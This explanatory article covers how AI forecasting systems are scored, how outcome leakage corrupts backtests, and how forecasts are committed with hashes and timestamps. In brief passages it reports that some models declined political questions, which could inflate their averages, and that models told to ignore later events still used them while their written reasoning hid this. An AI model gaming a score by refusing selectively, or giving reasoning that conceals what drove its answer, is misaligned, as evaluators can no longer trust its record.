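# Scoring and Logging AI Forecasts Before Outcomes Are Known

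## What a scored forecast is

A scored forecast is a probability recorded before an event and graded after it. The forecaster may be a person, a betting market or a computer program. It assigns a probability, say 70%, to a clearly stated outcome, and once the result is known, a fixed formula turns the gap between the probability and the result into a score. The best-known formula comes from a meteorologist who wanted to grade forecasts of rain. Researchers now apply it to AI systems, which will give a probability for almost anything, from an interest-rate decision to a war. Harford observes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that experts and language models can both justify nearly any prediction plausibly. That is a good reason to grade the probability as well as read the explanation.

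### One outcome and many

On the eve of the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, published forecasts of the chance of a Democratic Senate majority differed widely. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists 82% from Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin, 79% from Morris's own model, about 76% on the betting markets Polymarket and Kalshi, and a coin flip from *The Economist*. Metaculus, which pools its users' forecasts, showed 72.1% on its *2026 US Midterm Elections* page before the vote. The Democrats won the Senate majority, as Rowe reported in *What Senate races are left to be decided* (2026).

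Neither that result nor a Republican Senate could have shown whether the 72% forecast was right, because it left the Republicans a 28% chance, and things with a 28% chance happen more than one time in four. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. The result is also a poor way to rank the forecasters, because whoever gave the winning side the highest probability comes first, so a pundit who had declared a Democratic Senate certain would have beaten Silver.

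The difficulty is easier to see with a die, because the true probability is known. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) uses the example of forecasting whether a roll will come up six. The best possible forecast is one in six. But each roll either is a six or isn't, so on five rolls out of six, someone who said "impossible" looks more accurate than someone who gave the correct probability. The correct forecaster's advantage shows reliably only over many rolls, and measuring it requires a score.

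The usual one is the Brier score. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the difference between that and the probability, square it, and average over all the questions. For N questions with probabilities pᵢ and outcomes oᵢ:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. On the Monday before the election, Silver gave the Democrats an 80% chance of winning the Senate, according to Raw Story's *Legendary pollster sees major swing in final midterm prediction* (2026). They won, so that forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Had they lost, it would have scored (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

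Neither score is enough to judge Silver as a forecaster. Suppose a forecaster says 80% a few hundred times. If those events happen 80% of the time, the average score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If they happen only 60% of the time, the average is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 the forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Likewise, over 600 rolls of the die with 100 sixes, "one in six" averages 0.139 and "impossible" averages 0.167. Because the error is squared, a forecaster can expect its best average score by reporting the probability it actually believes.

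Real sets tend to be smaller than that. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) scores forecasts for 16 races. The company's superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments, averaged 0.086 against 0.101 for Polymarket's prices, assuming the Democrat won the still uncounted race in Alaska (0.108 against 0.130 otherwise). The two favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the eventual winner 52% and Polymarket gave him 43%. By the Brier formula, that race accounts for about two fifths of the superforecasters' lead, even though 52% is close to even odds. Sixteen races are much better than one, but still not many for telling two competent forecasters apart.

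A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, when a calibrated weather app gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

### A question from start to finish

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses a tournament for AI forecasting programs, or bots, that Metaculus ran between January and April 2026. The tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. One question was whether OpenAI would file an S-1, the registration document for a stock-market listing, with the US securities regulator before 15 March 2026.

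The first part is the wording, which is fairly precise here because it names the company, the document, the recipient and the deadline. But a company can submit its papers confidentially, so the question also needs a rule, set beforehand, on whether that counts. Under the rules of a similar betting question, *Will OpenAI file for an IPO by May 29 2026*, a confidential submission counts only if OpenAI or a consensus of credible reporting confirms it.

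Next the bot makes its forecast. Metaculus gives its own bots a prompt containing the question, some background, the resolution rules, a summary of recent news and the date. The prompt instructs the model to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one way the answer could be No and one way it could be Yes, and to finish with a percentage. Suppose the percentage is 10%. The organiser then records that figure with the time, the exact wording and the version of the system, where the bot's owner cannot alter it.

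After the deadline, somebody resolves the question by applying its written rules to what happened. The betting question about a filing by 29 May was still open in late May, so the March question must have resolved No. The forecast of 0.1 therefore scored (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. If OpenAI had filed in time, the same forecast would have scored 0.81.

The last step is inference, and this question alone supports hardly any. A bot that forecast 1% scored better than one that forecast 10%, but it may have had less information about OpenAI's plans. The tournament's evidence is in the average scores across its 297 questions. Metaculus uses its own formula for those scores, but the logic is the same.

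### Why the record has to come first

Forecasts reconstructed after the outcome, rather than recorded beforehand, nearly always make the forecaster look more accurate than they were, even when nobody lies.

One cause is faulty memory. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports a survey in which Americans rated the state of their democracy in past years on a scale from 0 to 100. Democrats surveyed in July 2026 gave 2017 a rating of 63, while those surveyed in 2017 had given it 56. For 2024, the later rating was lower, at 52 compared with 62 at the time. These were opinions, not forecasts, but a forecaster who only half remembers saying "quite likely" could easily recall it as 85% once the event has happened.

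Reporting only some forecasts can make a record look much better than it is. If fourteen of twenty 70% forecasts come true, the Brier score is 0.21. Leaving out the six misses improves it to 0.09, even though every remaining forecast is genuine. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that a founder's AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes the story, and it may well be true, but readers can't tell how many people with similar programs lost their money. The founder's firm, Preseen, also placed third among more than 1,200 entrants in a Metaculus tournament that spring, according to Bright Line Watch. That result is less dramatic but better evidence, because the table also includes the entrants who did worse.

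Rewording a question after the outcome is known can also change a forecast's score. One question in the Bright Line Watch report was whether a senior US military leader on active duty would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post in 2025–2026. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, filed to run for Congress in January 2026, less than six months after leaving active service, and under the fine print that counted as a Yes. The Metaculus crowd forecast was 7% when the question resolved, for a Brier score of 0.86. Someone who could reword the question afterwards might claim that it meant only officers still in uniform, which would make the answer No and the score 0.005.

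Two AI systems, Preseen and FutureSearch, gave that question 100% and 99%. Their near-perfect scores deserve little credit as forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) dates both answers to July, months after Lacore had filed. The systems had found a fact that the crowd had missed, which is useful research but not foresight. A forecast therefore has to be recorded before the event itself, not just before the question officially resolves. A language model may also have seen the outcome in its training data. The benchmark ForecastBench asks only about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, and Epoch AI names avoiding this problem as the advantage of doing so.

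### Where the practice came from

Brier (1950) set out the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* while working at the US Weather Bureau. The worry behind it was that forecasters would game the grading by forecasting something other than what they thought. Brier's worked example has ten forecasts of rain, which score 0.19. His formula adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so scores range from 0 to 2. The version now common for yes-or-no questions would give half that figure, 0.095, so comparing an old score with a new one requires checking which version each uses.

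The psychologist Philip Tetlock applied the practice to politics. As Harford recounts, Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from experts in the 1980s, waited for the results, and reported in a 2005 book that the experts had barely beaten chance. Tetlock and colleagues later ran forecasting tournaments and found a minority of reliably good forecasters, whom a 2015 book called superforecasters.

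Language models began forecasting around 2022 and did poorly at first. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, tested them on thousands of old tournament questions and found them far less accurate than human experts. *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023) described a live trial in a three-month tournament with 51 questions and 843 human forecasters. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, added a news search and pooled several answers, and the resulting forecasts were nearly as accurate as the human crowd's. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no statistically significant gap between a team of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots.

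### What an AI forecaster consists of

Most of those bots combine a language model with a search tool, a routine that runs the model several times and a step that combines the answers. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of the model research the question separately, each choosing its next search based on the last, and each returns a probability with its reasoning. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), which tests the system's resistance to fake news, reports that it uses ten copies. A supervising copy looks for disagreements, runs its own searches to settle them and gives a single probability. A formula then moves that probability further from 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. For example, a model may give 60% for an event whose true chance is 85%.

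Repeating a forecast is worthwhile because Alur and colleagues found that single runs are unstable. One run may miss the key article, another may use the wrong base rate (the frequency with which events of that kind happen), and occasionally the model's built-in randomness produces an extreme answer. A plain average of the runs was hard to beat. Asking a supervisor model to read all the forecasts and weigh them gave worse results, because it put too much weight on the outliers. The supervisor helped only when it instead looked up the points on which the forecasts disagreed.

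Other builders use fewer parts. According to *One Fabrication Is Enough*, the system that Elon Musk's company xAI entered on ForecastBench makes eight independent forecasts, with at most six searches each, and reports their mean, with no supervisor or correction. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, reports that 86% of the prize-winners in its autumn 2025 tournament combined several forecasts, and that winners called a model about 28 times per question, against 7 for the rest. It also cites a live test in which removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times worse. A track record therefore belongs to the whole system, and if the owner changes the model, the news source or the number of runs, the old scores are those of a different forecaster.

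### Accuracy and reliance

The scores in such a record measure how accurate the system is on the kind of question tested, but they only partly help someone judge whether to rely on it for a particular decision. An average Brier score weights every question equally, and Alur and colleagues complain that the live benchmarks include questions on chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. Errors on those questions do no harm, while the decision may be one that can be made only once and has serious consequences if it is wrong. Harford adds that experts and decision-makers often gain as much from working through a forecast together as from the final number, and they miss that benefit if they buy the forecast instead.

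On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch for the chance that Americans' rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. It answered 7%, with 212 sources, after five minutes and at a cost of $8. Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but it is not a score, and the forecasts cannot be scored before 2040. Alexander then asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, for which his own movement was campaigning. The systems gave it 1% and 2.2%. He set those numbers aside because he thought such an unusual event was outside what these systems are probably good at, and he admitted that this looked bad for someone urging others to trust them. He may have been right about the treaty or he may have been making excuses, and a good average score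 on elections and company filings would not settle which.

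## Choosing and wording the questions

Testers of AI forecasters must choose between a live test and a backtest. In a live test, nobody knows the outcomes when the system makes its forecasts, but the tester can't score them until the events happen, often months later. In a backtest, the system answers questions about past events using only information that was public at some earlier date. The scores are ready the same day, so developers like backtests for comparing versions of a system. The drawback of a backtest is leakage, where the forecaster gets information about the outcome that the tester meant to hide.

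### How outcomes leak into a backtest

Sometimes a question's inclusion in a test reveals the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a researcher in 2025 backtesting a model on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so only No could have been confirmed by 2025. A model that knows the test date can infer the answer without knowing anything about her health.

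Paleka and colleagues found questions that could have resolved only one way by the time of testing in two published datasets. They made up at least 3.8% of the dataset behind Halawi and colleagues' near-human result, and at least 10% of a dataset by Tao and colleagues. The first dataset covered questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could resolve that early only as Yes. Exploiting 3.8% of the questions would improve a forecaster's average Brier score by only about 0.01 if it would otherwise have answered 50% to all of them, and there is no proof that any model did so. Testers can avoid the problem by keeping only questions for which they could already have confirmed either answer.

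Questions that a model writes afterwards from news articles are worse, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked in October. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from this dataset, without giving it any news, and it picked the right answer from four options up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that over 40% of the questions their pipeline had selected contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this, and they had to add a step to rewrite or discard those questions.

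Most backtests rely on a search engine's date filter to exclude pages from after a cutoff date, but the filter often lets later information through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested date filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with roughly 100 pages per question. Google returned at least one page with strong evidence from after the cutoff for 71% of the questions, and at least one page that stated the answer for 41%. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

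The causes are ordinary. The owners of a missile-launch database from 2017 had kept updating it until 2023. A harmless article from 2016 had a box of related stories beside it, and one of them gave the answer, a North Korean launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and showed no war, which answered a question about war by 2024.

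El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on 93 questions from 2025 for which at least one page had stated the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with strongly leaking pages. These questions are the worst cases, so leaks would improve the score on a whole backtest by less, but the difference here is about nine times the superforecasters' lead over Polymarket on the Senate races.

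Even if a filter removed every page published after the cutoff date, today's search engine would still rank the remaining pages, and its rankings can reflect later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about US politics, although the date wasn't associated with US politics until the Capitol riot of 2021.

A model can also know an outcome without searching, because its training data may run past its maker's stated cutoff. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026 to find the month in which a model's accuracy reached its floor. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash matched their stated cutoffs. OpenAI gives April 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, but the model's accuracy reached its floor only in June. GPT-5.6 Sol has a stated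 cutoff of February and reached its floor in June, though resampling the questions gave months from March to June. The release date is a safer limit than the stated cutoff, since nothing later can be in the model's weights.

A model told to ignore later events still uses some of what it knows about them. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models about 470 Metaculus questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some questions had resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff and the rest after every cutoff, so a model that followed the instruction should have done equally well on both sets. The instruction closed 48% of the performance gap between the two sets. About 98% of the reasoning the models wrote out didn't mention later events, so reading it would not have revealed that they were using later knowledge.

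### Measuring and correcting the leak

That before-and-after comparison does not conclusively show leakage. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tried it on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, the pattern that auditors read as leakage. A model's training data is legitimately more informative about the months just after training than about later ones, and Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate this effect from memorised outcomes. Some of the remaining 52% may therefore reflect this legitimate advantage.

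They also work out how much a partial leak is worth. Let b be the Brier score the model would have earned honestly on a question, and w the fraction of the distance to the true outcome that the leak moves its forecast. The error shrinks to (1 − w) times its honest size, and squaring it gives an undeserved gain of:

b × w × (2 − w)

Suppose an honest forecast is 40% and the event happens, for a Brier score of 0.36 (lower is better). If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. That is three quarters of the improvement from forecasting 100%.

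To check this kind of reasoning against known leaks, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on documents that differed only in that one copy's set stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. One document stating the outcome of each question improved the score by about 0.01, and 64 per question improved it by 0.063.

To correct a real score, a tester estimates how much leakage improved it and adds that amount back to the Brier score. The estimate requires a reference from outside the backtest. One option is a clean second model whose knowledge fades with time in the same way. With this method, five models whose raw scores had looked suspicious showed no significant leakage, though it could have missed effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.1. The other option is a known cutoff, where memorised answers should stop abruptly. GPT-5.5's scores worsened by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff relative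 to a clean reference, which suggests a leak. That figure applies only near the cutoff, so a tester can't use it to correct a whole backtest.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) measures leakage inside each forecast. The method splits the model's explanation into single claims, estimates how far each claim moved the forecast, and checks when it became public. On 827 questions too recent for any of the three models tested to have memorised, claims from after the permitted date still had between 16.7% and 18.5% of the weight in the forecasts when search was filtered by date. Checking every claim and discarding the late ones reduced this share to between 2.7% and 4.2%.

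The alternative is to control what the system can read. *FutureSim* (2026) replaces live search with 7.36 million stored news articles. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) keeps the live web but uses a language model to block pages that were published too late or reveal the answer. That model is shown the answer, however. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) criticizes this method because the model once blocked a legitimate forecast of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast was correct.

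Their own backtest is among the most careful so far. All 287 questions share one forecast date, 1 July 2026, which falls after the month FinCutBench measured for GPT-6 Astra. The systems search about 20 million news pages that a crawler saved before that date, plus live pages that a screening model checks without seeing the question or the answer. Searching only the saved pages, which cannot leak the answers, gave about four fifths of the improvement from search.

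Even this test is flawed, because some of the question writers could see the outcomes. Also, every question had resolved by 17 September, although the longest deadlines fall at the end of 2026, so the questions with later deadlines all resolved early, as the Sudan question did. Backtests are good enough for choosing between versions of a system, but a claim about how well it forecasts should rest on a live test.

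### Wording a question

A usable question states the event, the deadline, the source that settles it, and how to resolve unclear cases. "Will Russia and NATO clash this winter?" is impossible to score because two honest people could disagree about whether a clash took place.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, include a question on whether a NATO member would shoot down a Russian drone over NATO territory in late 2025. A full version for early 2027 could read:

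> Will the armed forces of a NATO member shoot down at least one Russian military drone over the territory of a NATO member between 1 January and 31 March 2027 (UTC)? The question resolves Yes if the defence ministry of the country where it happened confirms both the shootdown and the drone's origin by 14 April 2027, and No otherwise. Territorial waters count. A drone that crashes by itself or because of jamming does not count. If the ministry says it cannot tell whose drone it was, the question resolves No.

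Some of these rules are arbitrary. Jamming could just as well count, as long as the rule says so before anyone forecasts. A precise rule can also exclude events that many people would call a clash. If saboteurs cut a cable in the Baltic, for example, this question would still resolve No. The solution is to write a second question about cables, because broadening the first one afterwards would bring back the original problem.

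Numerical questions need the same care. Wang and colleagues ask whether the first estimate of UK economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the first quarter. They name the Office for National Statistics release of 13 August as the source. They specify the first estimate because statisticians revise such figures. They set the threshold by a fixed rule, using the latest value before the forecast date, so nobody could pick one that suited the outcome.

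The source also has to publish the figure. An expert who checked 100 of Bosse and colleagues' questions found three that needed to be annulled, or dropped unscored. For two of them, the permitted sources didn't publish the necessary data, and for the third, a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. A question writer can check in a minute whether the source published the same figure last time.

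### Where questions come from

Writing hundreds of questions by hand is slow, so most tests take them from prediction markets and forecasting sites or generate them from data series. Market questions come with wording, rules and a crowd forecast. The forecast is useful for comparison, but a system may copy it. Users also choose topics they enjoy. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 questions from an early version of ForecastBench, in which 468 of the 914 Polymarket questions are about sport. Manifold, where people bet play money, has questions such as whether the person who wrote the question will go to the gym that day.

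Data-series questions come from a template. A program fills in a stock, a weather station or a country, and the question is whether a number will be higher on a later date. Such questions are precise, quick to produce and easy to resolve, but those from the easiest series to query can outnumber all the others. In the same breakdown, 3,220 questions, just over half, came from one database of armed conflict. They all took one of two forms, both about whether some type of violent event would become more frequent in a given country. A system could do well on them by using the way such counts usually change, without understanding any particular war.

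In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment argues that data-series questions favour AI because they have long histories and clear base rates, while its clients ask about unfamiliar situations with little data. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells human forecasts, but its point about topics still holds. ForecastBench limits this effect by giving equal weight to the average scores on market and data-series questions, however many there are of each.

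The mix of topics matters because accuracy varies so much between them. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100, the systems that Wang and colleagues tested averaged 63.2 on health and 49.1 on culture. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 24 health questions and 16 culture questions. Still, a tester could raise a system's overall score just by adding health questions. Someone who wants forecasts about export controls should test a system on export controls and similar policy decisions, and report scores by topic.

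### Letting AI write and resolve the questions

Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch use AI agents to go beyond both sources. They started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. One agent researched each text on the web and proposed up to seven rough questions, and another added exact criteria. Other agents graded every question for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could resolve it, and only those with top marks on all three were kept. After this grading and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 of the 14,073 candidates remained.

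FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that about 96% of its questions are usable, based on three annulments in an expert's sample of 100. It compares this with Metaculus, which annuls roughly 8% of its questions. But the 95% interval for FutureSearch's annulment rate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the sample is too small to show that its system does better. The questions cover more important topics than personal matters such as gym visits, and regulation is the largest group. However, relying on news articles skews the selection, with 121 questions about diplomacy over the war in Gaza and only 29 about elections.

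Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 helped when they disagreed. Compared with the expert's answers, they made four errors in 100 questions, two wrong answers and two missed annulments, for an estimated accuracy of about 95%. The hard cases were obscure events that might not have happened. A US attack on Greenland would be widely reported, but the US Treasury adding five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list might not be. On the sanctions question, the Gemini agents wrongly took a lack of search results to mean No.

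A few such errors can do a lot of damage to a good forecaster's score. If the resolver records a share e of the outcomes the wrong way round, a calibrated forecast of p scores worse, on average, by:

e × (1 − 2p)²

Recording an outcome wrongly doesn't change the Brier score of a 50% forecast. But a forecaster that gives 2% to events that happen 2% of the time should have an average Brier score of 0.020. If the resolver records two outcomes in a hundred wrongly, the average rises to 0.038, so the resolver's mistakes add nearly as much to the score as real uncertainty does.

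Errors in recorded outcomes also reward forecasters for stating less confidence than they have. Paleka and colleagues show this for the log score, which takes the logarithm of the probability given to the recorded outcome and so penalizes confident errors most heavily. If 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly and true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster that knows every true probability does best by never going below about 4% or above 96%.

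A model used as both forecaster and resolver may misread the same evidence in both roles. Gemini 3 Pro had both roles in the test by Bosse and colleagues, and it had the best score of the five models, 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. If two in a hundred outcomes were wrong, they could at most produce a gap of 0.02, slightly more than that lead. Nothing suggests that such errors produced the lead, but using a resolver from another company and having a person check every surprising result would remove the doubt.

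### The horizon and the final list

The horizon, the time between the forecast and the deadline, should match the decision that the forecasts are for. A company that needs six months to move a supplier learns little from a system's record of forecasting prices a week ahead. Paleka and colleagues warn that success over short periods may not carry over to long ones. Backtests are a poor way to check this for new models, because they can cover only the short time since the model's knowledge ends. GPT-6 Astra has financial knowledge up to June 2026, so a backtest in early December could cover about five months.

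Live tests can cover longer horizons, but their early results are misleading because a question about whether an event will happen by a deadline can resolve Yes early but can't normally resolve No until the deadline. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 30% to each of 100 events that might happen by 31 December, and 30 of them do, spread evenly over the period. Halfway through, 15 questions have resolved, all Yes, and the forecaster's Brier score on them is 0.49. At the end, with the 70 Nos included, the score is 0.21. Until the deadline, a system that answers Yes to every question would have a perfect score. The tester should therefore wait until a deadline has passed, score all the questions that share it together, and report each horizon separately. Good Judgment notes that ForecastBench's questions run from a week to ten years, but that those resolved so far are mostly short.

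The tester should fix the full list of questions, and the rules for annulling them, before the first forecast. When a pipeline keeps only one candidate question in nine, anyone who sees a system's forecasts while choosing could easily favour that system, even by accident. Wang and colleagues took companies in a fixed order from lists published before the forecast date, which is a simple way to prevent this. The rules should also cover missing answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some of the political questions in that test, and each was scored only on the questions it answered, so a system could improve its average by declining questions that look hard. Counting a refusal as a 50% forecast would prevent most of that.

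Events can settle a question on a fixed list before the forecasts are made. Bosse and colleagues' agents wrote their questions by 2 October 2025, and one asked whether the US government would be shut for at least five days in a row between 15 October and the end of the year. Research for the forecasts began on 21 October, when the government had already been shut for nearly three weeks, so the answer was already Yes. The rules should remove such questions regardless of how the systems answered them.

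## Recording a forecast so that it cannot be changed or selected later

Once the questions are fixed, the tester has to record the answers in a way that would convince someone who doesn't trust the tester. A forecaster can cheat in two ways, by changing a forecast after the event or by making many forecasts and showing only the good ones. Cryptography easily prevents changes, but it doesn't prevent selection because every forecast shown is genuine, so the tester also has to announce rules beforehand.

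### What to record

Someone checking a forecast needs to know which question it answers, when the system made it, and exactly which system that was.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact question, deadline and resolution rule | A small rewording can turn a bad forecast into a good one |
| Probability, unrounded | Rounding matters most near 0% and 100% |
| Scheduled time and actual time | A late run may have seen more news, or even the result |
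| Dated model version and settings | A provider can change the model behind a general name |
| Full prompt | Different wording can produce a different number |
| Tools allowed, searches made, copies of pages read | Others can check for leakage, even if the pages change later |
| Raw output, next to the number taken from it | The program that extracts the number can misread it |
| Failed runs, retries and refusals | Without them, only the successes remain |

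Some developers also record how the system reached its forecast. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system whose report lists a starting probability, the evidence for each adjustment and the final calculation. This makes it easier to find out why a forecast went wrong. An ordinary written explanation is less reliable, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had no influence on its forecast.

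### The 2026 World Cup

In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven language models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. Each model forecast each match twelve times, once for every combination of three forecast times, two prompts, and web search on or off. Their system handled the resulting 8,736 forecasts in four steps.

The system first registered the match by storing an identifier, the teams, the stage of the tournament, the scheduled kick-off and the rule for resolving the outcome. Only the score after 90 minutes plus stoppage time counted, so a knockout match that went to penalties resolved as a draw. Without that rule on file, someone could later credit a model for naming the team that went through.

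The system then collected the forecasts, using a program that checked every 15 minutes which ones were due and sent the prompts. The earliest forecasts came before each stage of the tournament, and the others about 24 hours and 2 hours before kick-off. Requests can run late, so the system stored the scheduled and actual time of each one. For three matches, the 24-hour forecasts missed their target time by more than 90 minutes. Leaving those matches out barely changed the main result, but nobody could have checked this without the actual times.

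The record of tool use mattered more, because models with access to web search used it for only 84.5% of their forecasts, and one model used it for 48.4%. A log that recorded only that search was enabled would not have shown that this model made about half of its forecasts without searching.

In the third step, validation, a program checked that each response had all its fields and that the probabilities added up to 1. If a response failed, the system could request one repair, and it kept the original. This happened for 206 of the 8,736 forecasts. The limit is important because an operator with unlimited retries could keep asking until the model gave a number they liked.

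Finally, the system resolved the matches, and it admitted official results to the database only after it had stored the forecasts.

The archive also shows why failed runs belong in the record. Its 9,984 attempts include those scheduled for an eighth model, Claude Fable 5. US sanctions interrupted data collection for that model, leaving 580 valid forecasts and 668 errors. Schröder and colleagues left it out of the main comparison but published the errors. Ranking it on the 580 forecasts would have been unfair because some stages were much harder to forecast than others. On the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, the median match scored 0.403 in the group stage and 0.663 in the semi-finals, so a model that missed the later rounds would have looked better than its rivals for that reason alone.

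The weakness in Schröder and colleagues' record is that they hashed the data only after the matches had been resolved. A hash is a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change to a file, so readers can check that the published data hasn't changed since then, but not that the forecasts existed before kick-off. To confirm the timing, they have to trust the researchers' database or find somebody who saved the forecasts from the public website before the match. There is no sign that anyone altered anything, and publishing one hash before each match would have removed the doubt with almost no extra work.

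### Committing to a forecast without revealing it

The simplest way to prove that a forecast was made before the outcome was known is to publish it. But rivals may copy a published forecast, a client may have paid to keep it private, or people may react to it. A commitment avoids these problems by fixing the forecast without revealing it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to the event from the previous section, a NATO member shooting down a Russian drone in early 2027.

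1. **Salt.** The forecaster generates a long random secret, called a salt.
2. **Hash.** The forecaster puts the question, the probability and the salt into one file and runs it through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a code of 64 characters. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code, or to work back from the code to the file.
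3. **Publish.** The forecaster publishes the code before the period starts and keeps the file.
4. **Reveal.** Later, the forecaster publishes the file, including the salt.
5. **Check.** Anyone can run the file through SHA-256 and compare the result with the published code.

The salt is needed because forecasts are easy to guess. A whole-number percentage from 0 to 100 has only 101 possible values. The SHA-256 code for the text "10" begins 4a44dc15, so a rival who sees that code can hash all 101 numbers in a fraction of a second and find the match. Adding the question to the file doesn't help if the question is public, because there are still only 101 files to try. A random salt of 32 bytes has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, which is too many for anyone to try.

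If the forecaster writes the percentage and the salt in the file with nothing between them, "1" followed by a salt of "07f3" is the same text as "10" followed by "7f3". The forecaster could then reveal either 1% or 10%, and both would pass the check. Labelling each field, or giving it a fixed length, prevents this.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a contest for AI agents that enforces these steps with programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single organisation controls. Each round has about seven yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. An agent hashes the round number, all its probabilities and a 32-byte salt together and submits the hash before a deadline. The contest stores Polymarket's prices at that deadline as a baseline. The agent then reveals its probabilities and salt, and a program recomputes the hash to check that it matches the one submitted.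 After the reveal deadline, anyone can have the program fetch the outcomes from the system that Polymarket uses and compute the scores.

Two features of this design are worth copying. One hash covers the whole round, so an agent can't reveal its three best forecasts and hide the other four. Agents must also reveal their forecasts by a deadline. If the deadline falls before the events, they have to reveal without knowing how well they did. But if some outcomes become clear before the deadline, an agent that has done badly can withhold its forecasts, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov specify no penalty for that.

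As of April 2026, the paper reported only simulated results. Its introduction states that all the numbers come from blockchain records, but a later note explains that they come from a simulation. A public ledger lets readers check such a statement, but someone still has to compare the reported numbers with the records.

### Proving the date

A hash contains no date, so the forecaster needs outside evidence of when it existed. A timestamp authority can provide this. It is an organisation that adds the time to a hash and signs both, usually under the internet standard RFC 3161. The signature arrives within seconds and proves that the authority had the hash by the recorded time, as long as the authority is honest and nobody has stolen its signing key.

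OpenTimestamps, a free service, removes the need to trust one organisation. It combines many hashes into one and records that hash in a block of the Bitcoin ledger, which proves that each file existed by the time of the block (Gracia, 2026, *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*). The disadvantage is having to wait for the block. Gracia sealed a written plan for each step of the study before running it, but for three steps the block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so only Gracia's own logs show that those plans came first.

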